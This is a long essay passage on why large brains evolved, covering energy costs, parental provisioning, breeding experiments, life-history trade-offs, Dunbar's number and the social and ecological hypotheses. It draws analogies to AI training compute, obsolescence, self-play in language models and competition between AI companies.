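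The brain takes a much larger share of the body's energy in children than in adults. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts its share of resting energy at 44 percent in a five-year-old and about 87 percent in a newborn, although Isler and van Schaik say only that it is over 60 percent in newborns. A child's brain is large relative to the body, and its tissue also uses more energy. According to *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, the brain's rate of glucose use rises to twice the adult level at age three or four and stays there until about nine.

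An animal cannot cut its brain's energy use when food runs short. The brain uses energy at nearly the same rate whatever the animal is doing, and an interruption in its energy supply can damage it permanently. A large-brained animal therefore needs a reliable source of food, and a good average intake may not be enough if one month a year is very bad.

Brain tissue uses more energy in some animals than in others. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, removed the brains of workers from 11 species of seed-harvesting ants in the southwestern United States and measured how much energy the living tissue used. The brain accounted for 38 percent of resting metabolism in the species with the smallest workers and 6 percent in those with the largest. Small workers had larger brains for their body size, and each milligram of brain also used more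 energy, perhaps because a tiny brain has to work harder to do the same job. Colony size made no difference once the researchers accounted for body size.

The species that had moved furthest from the ancestral form had brain tissue that used strikingly little energy. Perl and colleagues suggest that, as workers became larger, selection reduced the energy their brain tissue needed. Eleven related species are a small sample, and metabolism per gram fell across the whole body in the same species, so the reduction may not be specific to brains. But the result suggests that a lineage can sometimes evolve brain tissue that needs less energy instead of finding more energy to supply it.

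### Where the energy came from

In 1995 the anthropologist Leslie Aiello and the physiologist Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis. Humans seemed to have an ordinary resting metabolism for a mammal of our size, even though our brains use far more energy than expected. Aiello and Wheeler reasoned that some other organ must use less energy than expected. The gut was the obvious candidate, because gut tissue also uses a lot of energy and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. A small gut requires food that is easy to digest, so a richer diet with more meat would have allowed the gut to shrink, freeing energy for the brain. Across 18 species of monkeys and apes, they found that those with larger brains tended to have smaller guts.

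Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They compared brain size with the mass of other organs, controlling for fat-free body weight because fat varies so much between individuals that it can hide a trade-off or make one appear where none exists. Species with larger brains did not tend to have smaller guts, or smaller versions of other organs that use a lot of energy, but they did tend to carry less fat.

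Fat itself uses hardly any energy, but Isler and van Schaik point out that carrying it makes movement take more energy and makes it harder to escape from predators. They see fat and brains as alternative ways to survive a lean season, since an animal can live off stored fat or use its brain to find food that others miss. Humans have plenty of both, possibly because carrying fat takes less energy when walking on two legs. However, the result about fat came out of a test of something else, and they want to see it repeated on an independent sample.

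The trade-off between brain and gut does not hold as a general rule for mammals, but some lineages may still have made it. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that cichlid fish in Lake Tanganyika with larger brains have smaller guts. Birds show no such pattern, but across 194 species, those with larger brains have smaller flight muscles. Isler and van Schaik consider the human case open until someone collects good data on great apes' body composition.

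Their own expensive-brain hypothesis is broader. A lineage can support a larger brain by steadily taking in more energy, or by using less for something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. This fits the evidence better than the original version, partly because it is harder to refute. If the gut has not shrunk, the animal may have met the brain's energy needs in another way. The hypothesis is most useful where it predicts which animals should have been unable to support a larger brain.

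Humans seem to have increased their energy intake. Luppi and colleagues describe a shift to richer foods and then to cooking, which they date to *Homo erectus*. Cooking lets the body get more energy from food in much less time and with less work by the gut. But each generation has to learn to cook from the one before, so cooking probably helped already fairly capable brains grow further, and is less plausible as the start of the process.

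The claim that humans have an ordinary metabolism now looks doubtful as well. Isler and van Schaik reworked old measurements of chimpanzees and compared the animals with people of the same fat-free body mass. The chimpanzees used about 1,080 to 1,250 kilocalories a day at rest, 150 to 250 fewer than the humans. If a chimpanzee's brain uses 8 to 10 percent of the animal's resting energy, a human brain uses about 160 to 250 kilocalories a day more than a chimpanzee's. The higher human metabolism could therefore supply nearly all of the brain's extra energy, even if the gut used no less. However, the chimpanzee data are poor, because most of the 27 animals were infants and only five were over ten years old.

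A faster metabolism does not reliably produce a larger brain in other animals. Resting metabolism can account for up to 35 percent of the variation in relative brain size among primates, but the relation has not held up well in wider tests. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, found no direct effect of resting metabolism on brain size in birds or mammals after accounting for body temperature and newborn size. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, a 2025 study of mice from lines bred for high resting metabolism, reports better cognitive performance but no increase in brain size.

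A complete account of how animals met the energy needs of a larger brain would still not explain why it was useful. In *Brains and guts in human evolution*, Aiello called the change in diet a "prime releaser" of brain growth, meaning that it was necessary but need not have been the cause. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, similarly concludes that primate brains could grow much larger only in species that turned to a diet with more fruit. Ben‐Dor and Barkai classify the energy hypotheses as explanations of mechanism, so other theories must explain the selective pressure. However, if the benefits of a larger brain were as widespread as Isler and van Schaik suppose, energy supply could still explain most of the pattern of which species have large brains.

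### Who pays for a young brain

A growing brain needs energy before it can help the animal find food. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) call this the bootstrapping problem in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. Young animals are inexperienced, usually smaller than their rivals and more likely to die, and they must practise for a long time before they can forage like adults. If they also had to grow a large brain, most could not feed themselves. Parents can solve this problem by supplying the energy through egg yolk, the placenta, milk or food brought to the nest.

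Growth patterns fit this account. In vertebrates generally, the brain grows quickly while the parents provide energy and slows sharply once the young must support themselves. Bird species differ greatly in how they raise their chicks. Ducklings and other chicks that leave the nest soon after hatching start out with well-developed brains, but they find most of their own food, and their brains end up relatively small. The helpless chicks of crows and parrots hatch with much less developed brains, but their parents feed them until brain growth is complete, and they end up with larger brains for their size.

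Song and colleagues extended the idea to all the main groups of vertebrates, analysing newborn size in 2,580 species. In birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes such as sharks, species with larger newborns for their body size have larger brains as adults. They found no clear relation in amphibians or in ray-finned fishes, the group that includes most familiar fish. In a separate sample of 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies also had larger brains, and the combination of large newborns and a warm body had a greater effect than the two added together.

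A lower body temperature reduces energy use almost everywhere except in the brain, so the brain takes a larger share of the body's energy as temperature falls. The brain may also work less well in the cold. A large brain does not require warm blood, though. Sharks and their relatives are mostly cold-blooded but have brains about as large for their bodies as those of birds whose chicks feed themselves. The study covers only parental investment before birth or hatching, so it leaves out milk and food brought to the nest, which supply the energy for much of the brain growth in many species.

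Parents that put more energy and time into each offspring can raise fewer of them. Large-brained mammals have smaller litters or slower-growing young. They also live longer, but Isler and van Schaik report that the extra years do not fully make up for the lost births. Their populations therefore grow slowly even in good conditions. Above a certain brain size, a population recovers so slowly from droughts or epidemics that it is likely to die out. The researchers call this limit the "gray ceiling" and tentatively put it at 600 to 700 cubic centimetres for apes, about half the volume of a modern human brain.

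Humans could have exceeded this limit if fathers, grandmothers and other group members helped to feed mothers and children. Among meat-eating land mammals and among rodents, species in which others help the mother have larger brains. Among nonhuman primates, species with such help have smaller brains and produce more young. Isler and van Schaik explain the exception by noting that primate helpers mostly carry infants and seldom feed them, and that much of a primate's brain growth takes place in the womb. That may be right, but they made the explanation to fit a result that went against the general pattern.

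### Breeding for larger brains and better learning

Selective breeding experiments avoid the problem of telling cause from effect. In the best-known one, Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues at Uppsala University bred guppies with the largest brains for their body size in three populations, and those with the smallest in three others. After only two generations, relative brain size differed by about 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines.

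The team then fed females beside cards with either two or four symbols, with the food always next to the same number. When the team put up the cards without food, the large-brained females swam to the correct card first more often than the small-brained ones. They also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. This is direct evidence in guppies of the trade-off that Navarrete and colleagues did not find across mammals.

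The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test had measured learning. They suggested that the large-brained fish might have been hungrier and so had more practice, or might already have preferred four symbols to two. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied that all the fish had fed every day, and that untrained fish from the same populations showed no such preference. They also reported that large-brained males learned a maze faster when there were females at the end. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015) later found that the large-brained lines neither ate more readily nor digested their food more efficiently. The fish do not seem to have made up for their smaller guts in those ways, which makes it more likely that their larger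 brains involved a trade-off.

Another selection experiment on guppies complicates this result. Researchers bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, and these fish did better on several cognitive tests. According to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, studies of these lines have reported no reduction in gut size or number of offspring. Enlarging one region may reduce them too little to detect, so this is not a failed replication. But it suggests that evolution can sometimes improve ability with smaller tradeoffs by enlarging one region rather than the whole brain. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes Aiello, who was pleased to see such experiments but wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies until somebody tries it in mammals.

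Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. In each generation they gave the flies orange and pineapple jellies to lay eggs on, one of which contained bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both flavours without quinine, and raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more descendants. Within a few dozen generations the flies learned markedly better, and in at least one set of lines the improvement carried over to a different task with different stimuli.

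In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was scarce, larvae from fly lines bred for better learning competed less well than larvae from ordinary lines. This disadvantage appeared before the larvae were old enough to use the ability their parents had been selected for. Isler and van Schaik also cite the reverse experiment, in which flies bred to withstand harsh conditions became worse at learning. Using the ability has a separate drawback, as flies that had been through learning trials laid fewer eggs afterwards.

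Wild flies evidently already carried the genetic variation for better learning, since Mery and Kawecki needed so few generations to breed better learners. Natural selection had left that variation largely unused. The guppies responded even faster. In both animals, greater ability evolved easily under selective breeding, but its drawbacks in the wild apparently outweighed its benefits. This supports the idea that such drawbacks keep greater ability rare, at least for small improvements in simple kinds of learning. The experiments don't show that a few thousand generations of the same breeding would produce a fly or fish as clever as a crow.

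### The cost of growing up slowly

A large brain takes time to grow and much longer to fill with useful knowledge. The longer this takes, the more likely the animal is to die before it finishes.

Suppose half of all surviving young die every three months. A small mammal that matures at 3 months could instead spend 30 months growing and learning. It would have to survive another 27 months, or nine three-month periods, so only (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, of the animals alive at 3 months would reach maturity. Shulman gave the figure as 1 in 1,024 in his interview with Patel, which is correct if we count all ten periods from birth. The tenfold increase in learning time would therefore be worthwhile only if each survivor left at least 512 times as many offspring as it would have by maturing early.

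The general rule follows from multiplying two quantities. Let e^(−μt) be the chance of surviving to age t when the death rate is μ, and V(t) the number of surviving offspring that an animal can expect if it matures at that age. In a population of steady size, selection favours the age that makes e^(−μt) × V(t) as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

V′(t)/V(t) = μ

A further delay is worthwhile only if it raises the survivors' later reproduction by more than enough to make up for the young that die during it. In the example, about 21 percent of the young die each month, so each extra month of learning must raise the survivors' later reproduction by 26 percent. In a species that loses 2 percent of its young each year, an extra year has to raise it by only about 2 percent.

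Real death rates vary, and parents can lower them by guarding their young. Still, the calculation explains why a long childhood is workable for an elephant but not for a mouse. Isler and van Schaik call this a life-history filter. They use it to explain why tree squirrels and ground squirrels, which differ mainly in their risk from predators, also differ in relative brain size.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and the economist Arthur Robson built similar reasoning into a model of human evolution. They treated the brain as a capital investment that requires heavy inputs in childhood and yields returns over decades of skilled foraging. A longer life increases the return on a larger brain, and a larger return justifies putting more resources into survival, so intelligence and longevity rise together. In a 2001 passage that Econlib quotes, Robson argued that if our ancestors died at about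 the rate chimpanzees do, mortality had to fall for hunter-gatherers to recover what they invest in their children.

Comparisons between species fit the model. Barton and Capellini (2011) note in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals* that larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, mature later and live longer. But these traits all vary together, and Isler and van Schaik think it rather futile to ask which of them drives the others, because the trait that researchers measure most accurately tends to look the most important.

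Within a species, however, better learning can go with a shorter life. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports this trade-off in fruit flies, and flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40 percent less well when young. This is compatible with the opposite pattern across species. An animal with fixed resources that puts more into learning has less left for repairing its body, while a species with more resources and fewer predators can put more into both.

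Most octopuses live for only a year or two and are not fed by their parents after hatching, yet they are among the most intelligent animals. A long life and parental feeding make a large brain easier to support, but they can't be strict requirements.

### Do AI developers face the same costs?

Training an AI system also takes energy, so the brain's energy demand has a counterpart in AI and passes the first check of the transfer test. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, draws up to 700 watts, about 40 to 60 times as much as a human brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 55 to 80 million brains. No animal could support a brain that needed so much power, but a company can run such a data centre if the product is valuable enough.

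A developer could also spend the money on serving customers, hiring researchers or running small experiments, and it will stop enlarging a training run when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. This is the equilibrium condition again, with revenue in place of fitness. But an animal can only divide up the energy it can gather, whereas a company with a profitable use for more money can borrow it or sell shares, and so can keep spending until an extra dollar brings in no more than it costs to raise. Investors are somewhat like parents, since they pay for a model's development before it can earn anything.

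Shulman thought that this could raise spending a great deal. Patel put the cost of training GPT-4, an OpenAI model, at around 50 to 100 million dollars, and Shulman expected that continued success could justify runs of 100 billion. He estimated that wages make up 50 to 70 trillion dollars a year of the world economy, so a system that could do most human work would repay almost any investment. In the equation for brains, the value of extra ability, ∂W/∂A, is far higher for a machine whose thinking can be sold than for an elephant. Supplies of chips and electricity still limit the total, but that limit is unrelated to the energy needs of animals.

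Extra learning time is a much smaller burden for an AI developer than for a young animal. A training run costs roughly the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run and the hourly price of each chip, so a run that lasts ten times as long costs about ten times as much. Shulman contrasted this with the mouse or lizard, whose losses grow exponentially with time, and concluded that animals are badly under-trained compared with AI systems. Progress in AI still becomes more expensive, though, because each additional unit of compute reduces a model's error by less than the one before.

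Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a fault wastes a little time instead of the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. After a fault, the system restarted from the latest saved copy. When a young animal dies, by contrast, everything it has learned is lost unless others learned it too. A finished model can also be copied to any number of machines, while every animal has to grow and train its own brain.

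Obsolescence is a closer counterpart to mortality, because it does compound. Suppose that improvements in chips and methods multiply the results from a dollar of computing by e^g each year. If a run must end by a certain date and lasts L years, it uses technology that is L years old when it finishes. Its output is then proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This has the same form as the animal's problem, with g in place of the death rate, and it is greatest when L = 1/g. Shulman cited estimates from the research group Epoch that hardware efficiency doubled about every two years and algorithmic efficiency doubled in under a year. Together these make g slightly more than 1 per year, so the best run length is a little under a year. A developer that trained for three years would finish behind a rival that waited two years and then started with better hardware and algorithms.

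This limits how long a run should last, but it is a much weaker limit on how much compute the run can use. The developer can use ten times as many chips for the same number of months, whereas an animal cannot learn from several childhoods in parallel. Adding chips is difficult in practice because they must keep exchanging results and some steps of training depend on earlier ones. Obsolescence is also only a relative loss, because an outdated model can still do everything it could do before, and its developer can often continue training it with the improved methods.

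AI progress so far is consistent with this account. Shulman cited estimates that spending on the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months, while hardware and algorithms were also improving. Our ancestors took about two million years to roughly double the size of their brains, and they had to find more food to support each increase.

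## Did social life drive the growth of brains?

Large brains need so much food and take so long to grow that the animals that evolved them must have gained a lot from being cleverer. According to the social brain hypothesis, they gained most in their dealings with each other. In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly reported that lemurs live in groups like those of monkeys but are much worse than monkeys at learning about objects. She suggested that primate intelligence evolved within a social life that already existed.

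In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) asked why apes can solve hard problems in laboratories when life in the wild seems to require little reasoning. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains seemed to have an easy life, with plenty of food and few predators. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying, so better reasoning would seldom get them more termites. Humphrey found a harder problem in social life. In a colleague's laboratory, groups of rhesus monkeys lived in almost empty cages, but dealing with each other kept them busy. He compared social life to chess, where a player has to plan for replies that depend on the player's own moves.

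Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, sets out the main demands of social life. An animal may have to outwit rivals in its own group through deception and alliances, or keep track of many relationships so that quarrels do not break up the group. Animals that hunt together must coordinate. Groups also fight over territory, which favours those whose members work well together. Living in company also lets animals learn from one another. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford, in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, add that even solitary animals have to deal with neighbours and intruders, so group size may be a poor measure of how difficult social life is.

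### How an arms race keeps rewarding ability

As chimpanzees get cleverer, outwitting a rival gets harder, but fishing termites from a mound does not. Humphrey called the result a "ratchet". If clever animals do better socially and so leave more offspring, each generation competes with cleverer rivals than the last.

Gavrilets's mathematical model shows what this does to marginal returns. Let X be how effective a group is at some joint task. When the group faces nature, for instance in driving off a predator, its chance of success is

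P = X / (X + X₀)

where X₀ is the effectiveness that gives an even chance. When it faces a rival group of effectiveness Y, its expected share of the prize is

P = X / (X + Y)

(Gavrilets models many groups at once, but two are enough to show the difference.)

Suppose a group becomes 10 percent more effective. If it started at X₀, its success against nature rises from 50 to 52.4 percent. If it started at 100 times X₀, its success rises only from 99.0 to 99.1 percent. Against an equally effective rival, the same improvement raises its share from 50 to 52.4 percent, however effective both groups already are. A given proportional improvement therefore adds less fitness once animals have mastered their surroundings, but its benefit need not shrink while they compete with each other.

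In Gavrilets's simulations, the ability to collaborate evolved under a much wider range of conditions when groups competed with each other than when they faced nature. Against nature, members often did better by taking a share of the benefits and leaving the work to others. He suggests that this ability first evolved through conflict between groups and later proved useful for other things. His model deliberately leaves out language and culture, and can show only that such a history is possible. Flinn (2005) describes a similar view of the human brain as a "social tool", with hunting and foraging as secondary influences on its recent evolution.

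An arms race cannot go on forever, because when every animal becomes cleverer, no animal's share grows but all have larger brains to feed. In the model, ability stops increasing when a further increase would reduce fitness more than it raises it. Humphrey expected animals to run out of time before reaching that point. An animal that socialises all morning has to find food twice as fast in the afternoon. He noted that the chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania became less sociable in a year of poor harvest.

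### Dunbar's number

If Humphrey was right, species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. He named two apparent exceptions himself. Wolves have complex societies without seeming especially clever, and orang-utans are clever but mostly solitary. At the time, there was no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence.

The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar proposed simple measures in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992). He used the average size of a group to stand for social complexity. For the brain he used the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Across 36 genera of primates, this ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation in group size, while the ecological variables he tried showed no such relation. The fitted line was

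log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ C

where N is group size and C is the neocortex ratio.

Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, then applied the equation to people. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, so C is 1,006.5 / 245.3, or about 4.1. The logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613, and multiplying that by 3.389 and adding 0.093 gives 2.170, the logarithm of 148. This result is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the popular claim that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships.

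The human neocortex ratio is about 50 percent higher than that of any other primate, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. Because predicted group size grows as the ratio to the power of 3.389, overestimating the ratio by 10 percent also raises the prediction by 38 percent. Dunbar gave a 95 percent interval of 100 to 231, and his predictions from other measures of brain size ranged from 108 to 249.

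He also looked for real groups of about the predicted size among hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. In the nine societies with good counts, clans and villages averaged 148 people. But such societies also have camps of 30 to 50 people and tribes of 500 to 2,500. A prediction of 40 or 1,200 would also have matched a real type of group, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the analysis with more species and with methods that account for relatedness, since closely related species are not independent evidence. Their preferred analysis predicts a human group size of 69, with a 95 percent interval from 3.8 to 292. They concluded that this approach cannot establish a limit on human group size.

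Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts*, replied that his critics had used the wrong regression method. Ordinary least squares assumes that brain sizes are known exactly, and makes the line too shallow when they aren't. He prefers reduced major axis regression, which divides the least-squares slope by the correlation coefficient and so always gives a steeper line. On the same data, he reported, least squares predicts a human group size of 71 and his method predicts 158. In 1993, however, he had written that the choice of method made little difference. He also said that primates fall into four grades, each with its own line, and that Dunbar's number covers only meaningful relationships.

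In *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, Wartel and his colleagues answered that Dunbar's method overcorrects. When they applied it to their own data, it predicted groups of 290 people, or 404 if they included only monkeys and apes.

| Analysis | Predicted human group | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dunbar, 1993 | 148 | 100–231 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, preferred analysis | 69 | 4–292 |
| Lindenfors and colleagues, highest of the main analyses | 109 | 5–520 |
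| Lindenfors and colleagues, lowest of the main analyses | 16 | 2–128 |
| Wartel and colleagues, Dunbar's method, all primates | 290 | 226–372 |
| Wartel and colleagues, Dunbar's method, monkeys and apes | 404 | 301–543 |

The critics have the stronger case, because the prediction ranges from 16 to 404 depending on the method, which is too wide to be of much use. But the social brain hypothesis does not depend on this prediction. Group size and brain size could be related across primates even if the relation is almost no help in predicting group size for a single unusual species like ours.

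### Does the pattern hold in other animals?

Outside primates, group size predicts brain size less reliably. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) review evidence that birds living in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains for their body size than solitary birds or those in large flocks. The largest-brained whales and dolphins also live in medium-sized groups. This makes sense if lasting relationships are the difficult part of social life, since a bird in a flock of thousands doesn't need to know its neighbours.

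The idea that social life drove brain growth fits other groups of animals less well. Among carnivores, an analysis that included fossils found no general link between sociality and brain size, and an earlier positive result probably came from the dog family alone. Solitary African mole-rats have larger brains and more neurons than social ones, although differences in body size complicate the comparison. Solitary reptiles also have larger brains for their body size than social ones.

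Results for insects are inconsistent, perhaps because members of a colony divide the work. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that central processing regions became smaller when wasps evolved from solitary to social life. In the paper's simulation, when two agents with two neurons each interacted, their neural activity was about as varied as that of a solitary agent with three. The agents had no task, so this shows only that interacting with others might partly make up for having a smaller brain.

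Cephalopods are an even clearer exception. Most octopuses live alone and some eat each other, yet they have large brains for invertebrates. Basava and colleagues compared 79 cephalopod species and found that brain size was linked to habitat but not to the measures of sociality they used. A large brain therefore doesn't require a social life.

Overall, the evidence still supports a link between social life and intelligence. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) combined 584 results from 103 studies, covering 17 orders of animals. More social animals tended to have greater cognitive ability, whether the studies compared species, individuals of one species or animals as they developed. The link was about as strong in studies that measured brains as in those that tested performance. Basava and colleagues point out that most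 of these studies concerned primates, other mammals and birds, and that insects were the only invertebrates. So the link looks real in the most-studied animals, but nobody knows how far it extends beyond them.

### Which came first?

A correlation between group size and brain size can arise in several ways. Dunbar thinks each affects the other, on different timescales. A species' habitat determines how large its groups need to be, and over many generations this selects for a larger neocortex. Within an animal's lifetime, though, its brain limits how many relationships it can manage. Brains may instead have grown for some other reason, such as finding food, and only then made larger groups possible.

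Something else, such as body size, might increase both neocortex ratio and group size. Stout, in *Human Brain Evolution*, notes that larger primates tend to have higher neocortex ratios and, except for the very largest, live in bigger groups. When Dunbar compared group size with range size as predictors of neocortex ratio, he removed the effect of body size from range size but not from group size, which gave group size an advantage. In some later analyses, diet predicts primate brain size better than group size does.

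Social and ecological explanations may be hard to separate even with better statistics. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) found in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* that most social and ecological traits of primates vary together so closely that they form a single dimension. If species in large groups also tend to face complicated foraging, it is hard to tell by comparing living species which of the two their brains evolved for.

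Comparing individuals of one species avoids some of these problems, because differences in diet between species cannot explain the results. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018), in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, report that Australian magpies in larger groups do better on cognitive tests. In some of the species they review, animals in larger groups also reproduce more successfully. But a magpie might become cleverer by growing up among more birds, without any genetic difference, in which case the test results would not show that social life drove the evolution of larger brains.

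### Training AI against rivals

The AI counterpart of social rivalry is training against other learners. In self-play, a model plays a game against a copy of itself, and training adjusts its parameters to make winning moves more likely. The copy improves whenever the model does, so the model always faces an opponent at its own level.

Self-play has a long record in games. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined self-play with human games, and AlphaZero later learned from self-play alone. In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. The same year, OpenAI researchers trained simulated teams against each other at hide-and-seek. The teams were not rewarded for using tools, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over,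 and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to language models. A small model, Qwen3-4B, played noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a trading game against itself in text, and was rewarded only for the result of each game. Its average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent, although this training included no such problems. Another model, which had already been trained heavily in reasoning, gained only 1.4 points.

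Training against an improving opponent seems to have mattered. When the model trained against a fixed version of Google's Gemini, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 percent, but its reasoning improved less than in self-play and levelled off once it had found ways to exploit Gemini. In self-play, it won 51 to 52 percent of games against its own slightly earlier version throughout training. This is evidence only that the opponent kept pace, because two nearly identical players would split their games about evenly.

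Later work suggests that rivalry contributes less than these first gains implied. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 26 new games and added them to the original three. Qwen3-4B first learned to imitate a larger model's play, which raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 62.5 percent. Self-play then raised it to 64.9 percent. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Imitating the larger model's answers to ordinary reasoning problems, instead of its play, raised Qwen3-4B's average nearly as much, to 60.8 percent.

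### General ability or skill at the game?

An animal could become very good at social life without becoming good at much else. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* describes what may be such a case. Lemurs from species that live in larger groups were better at judging whether a person was watching a piece of food, but no better at a test unrelated to social life. Humphrey thought that human intelligence was still mainly suited to dealing with people, and gave the example of a gambler who keeps betting on red as if the wheel would eventually give in. But he also suspected that treating plants or clay as partners in an exchange had helped people invent farming and pottery.

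Self-play in a single game produces narrow skill. The best chess and Go programs cannot do anything else, however strong their opponents. But language models start with broad knowledge and reason about each move in words, so a habit learned in a game can be useful elsewhere. Liu and colleagues had another model label Qwen3-4B's reasoning in games and mathematics. Case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 percent of games and 71 percent of mathematical solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of solutions, perhaps because fewer of those problems called for them.

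Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, are less optimistic about rewarding a model only for winning, because this can also teach it rules of thumb that work in just one game. When they reran the *SPIRAL* method on the same small model, the model's score on a 2023 mathematics contest fell from 50 to 45 percent. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 percent on that contest. When Feng and colleagues added a reward for abstract reasoning, judged by GPT-4, the score rose to 60 percent. The contest has only 40 problems, so the fall amounts to two problems, but the disagreement with the original result is much larger.

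Training on a wider variety of games seems to help. Li and colleagues found that imitating play from 23 families of games instead of 4 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5 percent, with the same amount of data. The largest gains were in the skills the games use most. Scores rose by 28.5 points in logical reasoning, 13.2 in mathematics and 6.7 in factual knowledge. For one of their four models, Mistral-Nemo, ordinary reasoning problems worked better than games by 5.8 points. The right games are also hard to choose in advance. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, measured how similarly training on different games changed a model, and found that this similarity barely predicted whether training on one game would help with another.

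Competition can also stop making the competitors better. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and neither can improve. Animals in a group can always try a new trick, which may be why social life could keep rewarding intelligence for so long. Developers can have models generate their own training problems, but *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that such training often collapses after early gains, partly because the new problems keep testing the same skills in different words.

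A related method, in which a model trains on its own answers without a rival, has reached a similar plateau. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) show one model improving from 37.1 to 40.3 percent and a larger one from 45.3 to 50.6 percent by the third round. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. Yu and colleagues also note that most self-play research uses tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, which isn't true of creative writing or scientific ideas.

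The analogy therefore passes the first check of the transfer test and only part of the second. An improving rival keeps a learner challenged in both evolution and AI training, but an AI developer has to supply a contest complex enough to be worth winning. On the third check, the language-model experiments show some general benefit, mostly in small models and often less than imitation provides.

### Rivalry between companies

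Competition between AI companies has a different effect. When a company trains a larger model because a competitor has done so, it only spends more on inputs and doesn't give the model an opponent to learn from.

The formula for rival groups shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth V, and each wins a share equal to its share of their total spending. A company that spends x against a rival's y makes a profit of

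V × x / (x + y) − x

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives V × y / (x + y)² = 1. Two equal companies will therefore each spend V/4, which together is half the value of the market. With five companies, total spending rises to 80 percent of V. This calculation leaves out the fact that better models can also enlarge the market.

Such a race can keep compute growing even when each extra unit improves the AI models less than the last, as long as a small lead still wins customers. It can therefore delay a plateau caused by lack of investment, but it cannot prevent one that occurs because more compute no longer helps. Spending in this model is proportional to V, so if investors halve their estimate of the market, the companies halve their spending.

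## Did difficult or changing environments reward larger brains?

According to the ecological hypothesis, brains grew mainly because better memory and problem solving brought in more food. Leaves grow almost everywhere in a forest, but ripe fruit appears on scattered trees for a few weeks at a time. A monkey that remembers where the fruit trees are, and roughly when each one ripens, wastes less effort than one that wanders. Other foods lie underground or inside shells, and an animal has to learn how to get them out.

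### Diet against group size

The best-known test is *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), by Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham. They compared more than 140 primate species, allowing for body size and shared ancestry, and found that fruit eaters had brains about 25 percent larger than leaf eaters. Once the analysis included diet, none of their measures of social life, including group size, helped predict brain size.

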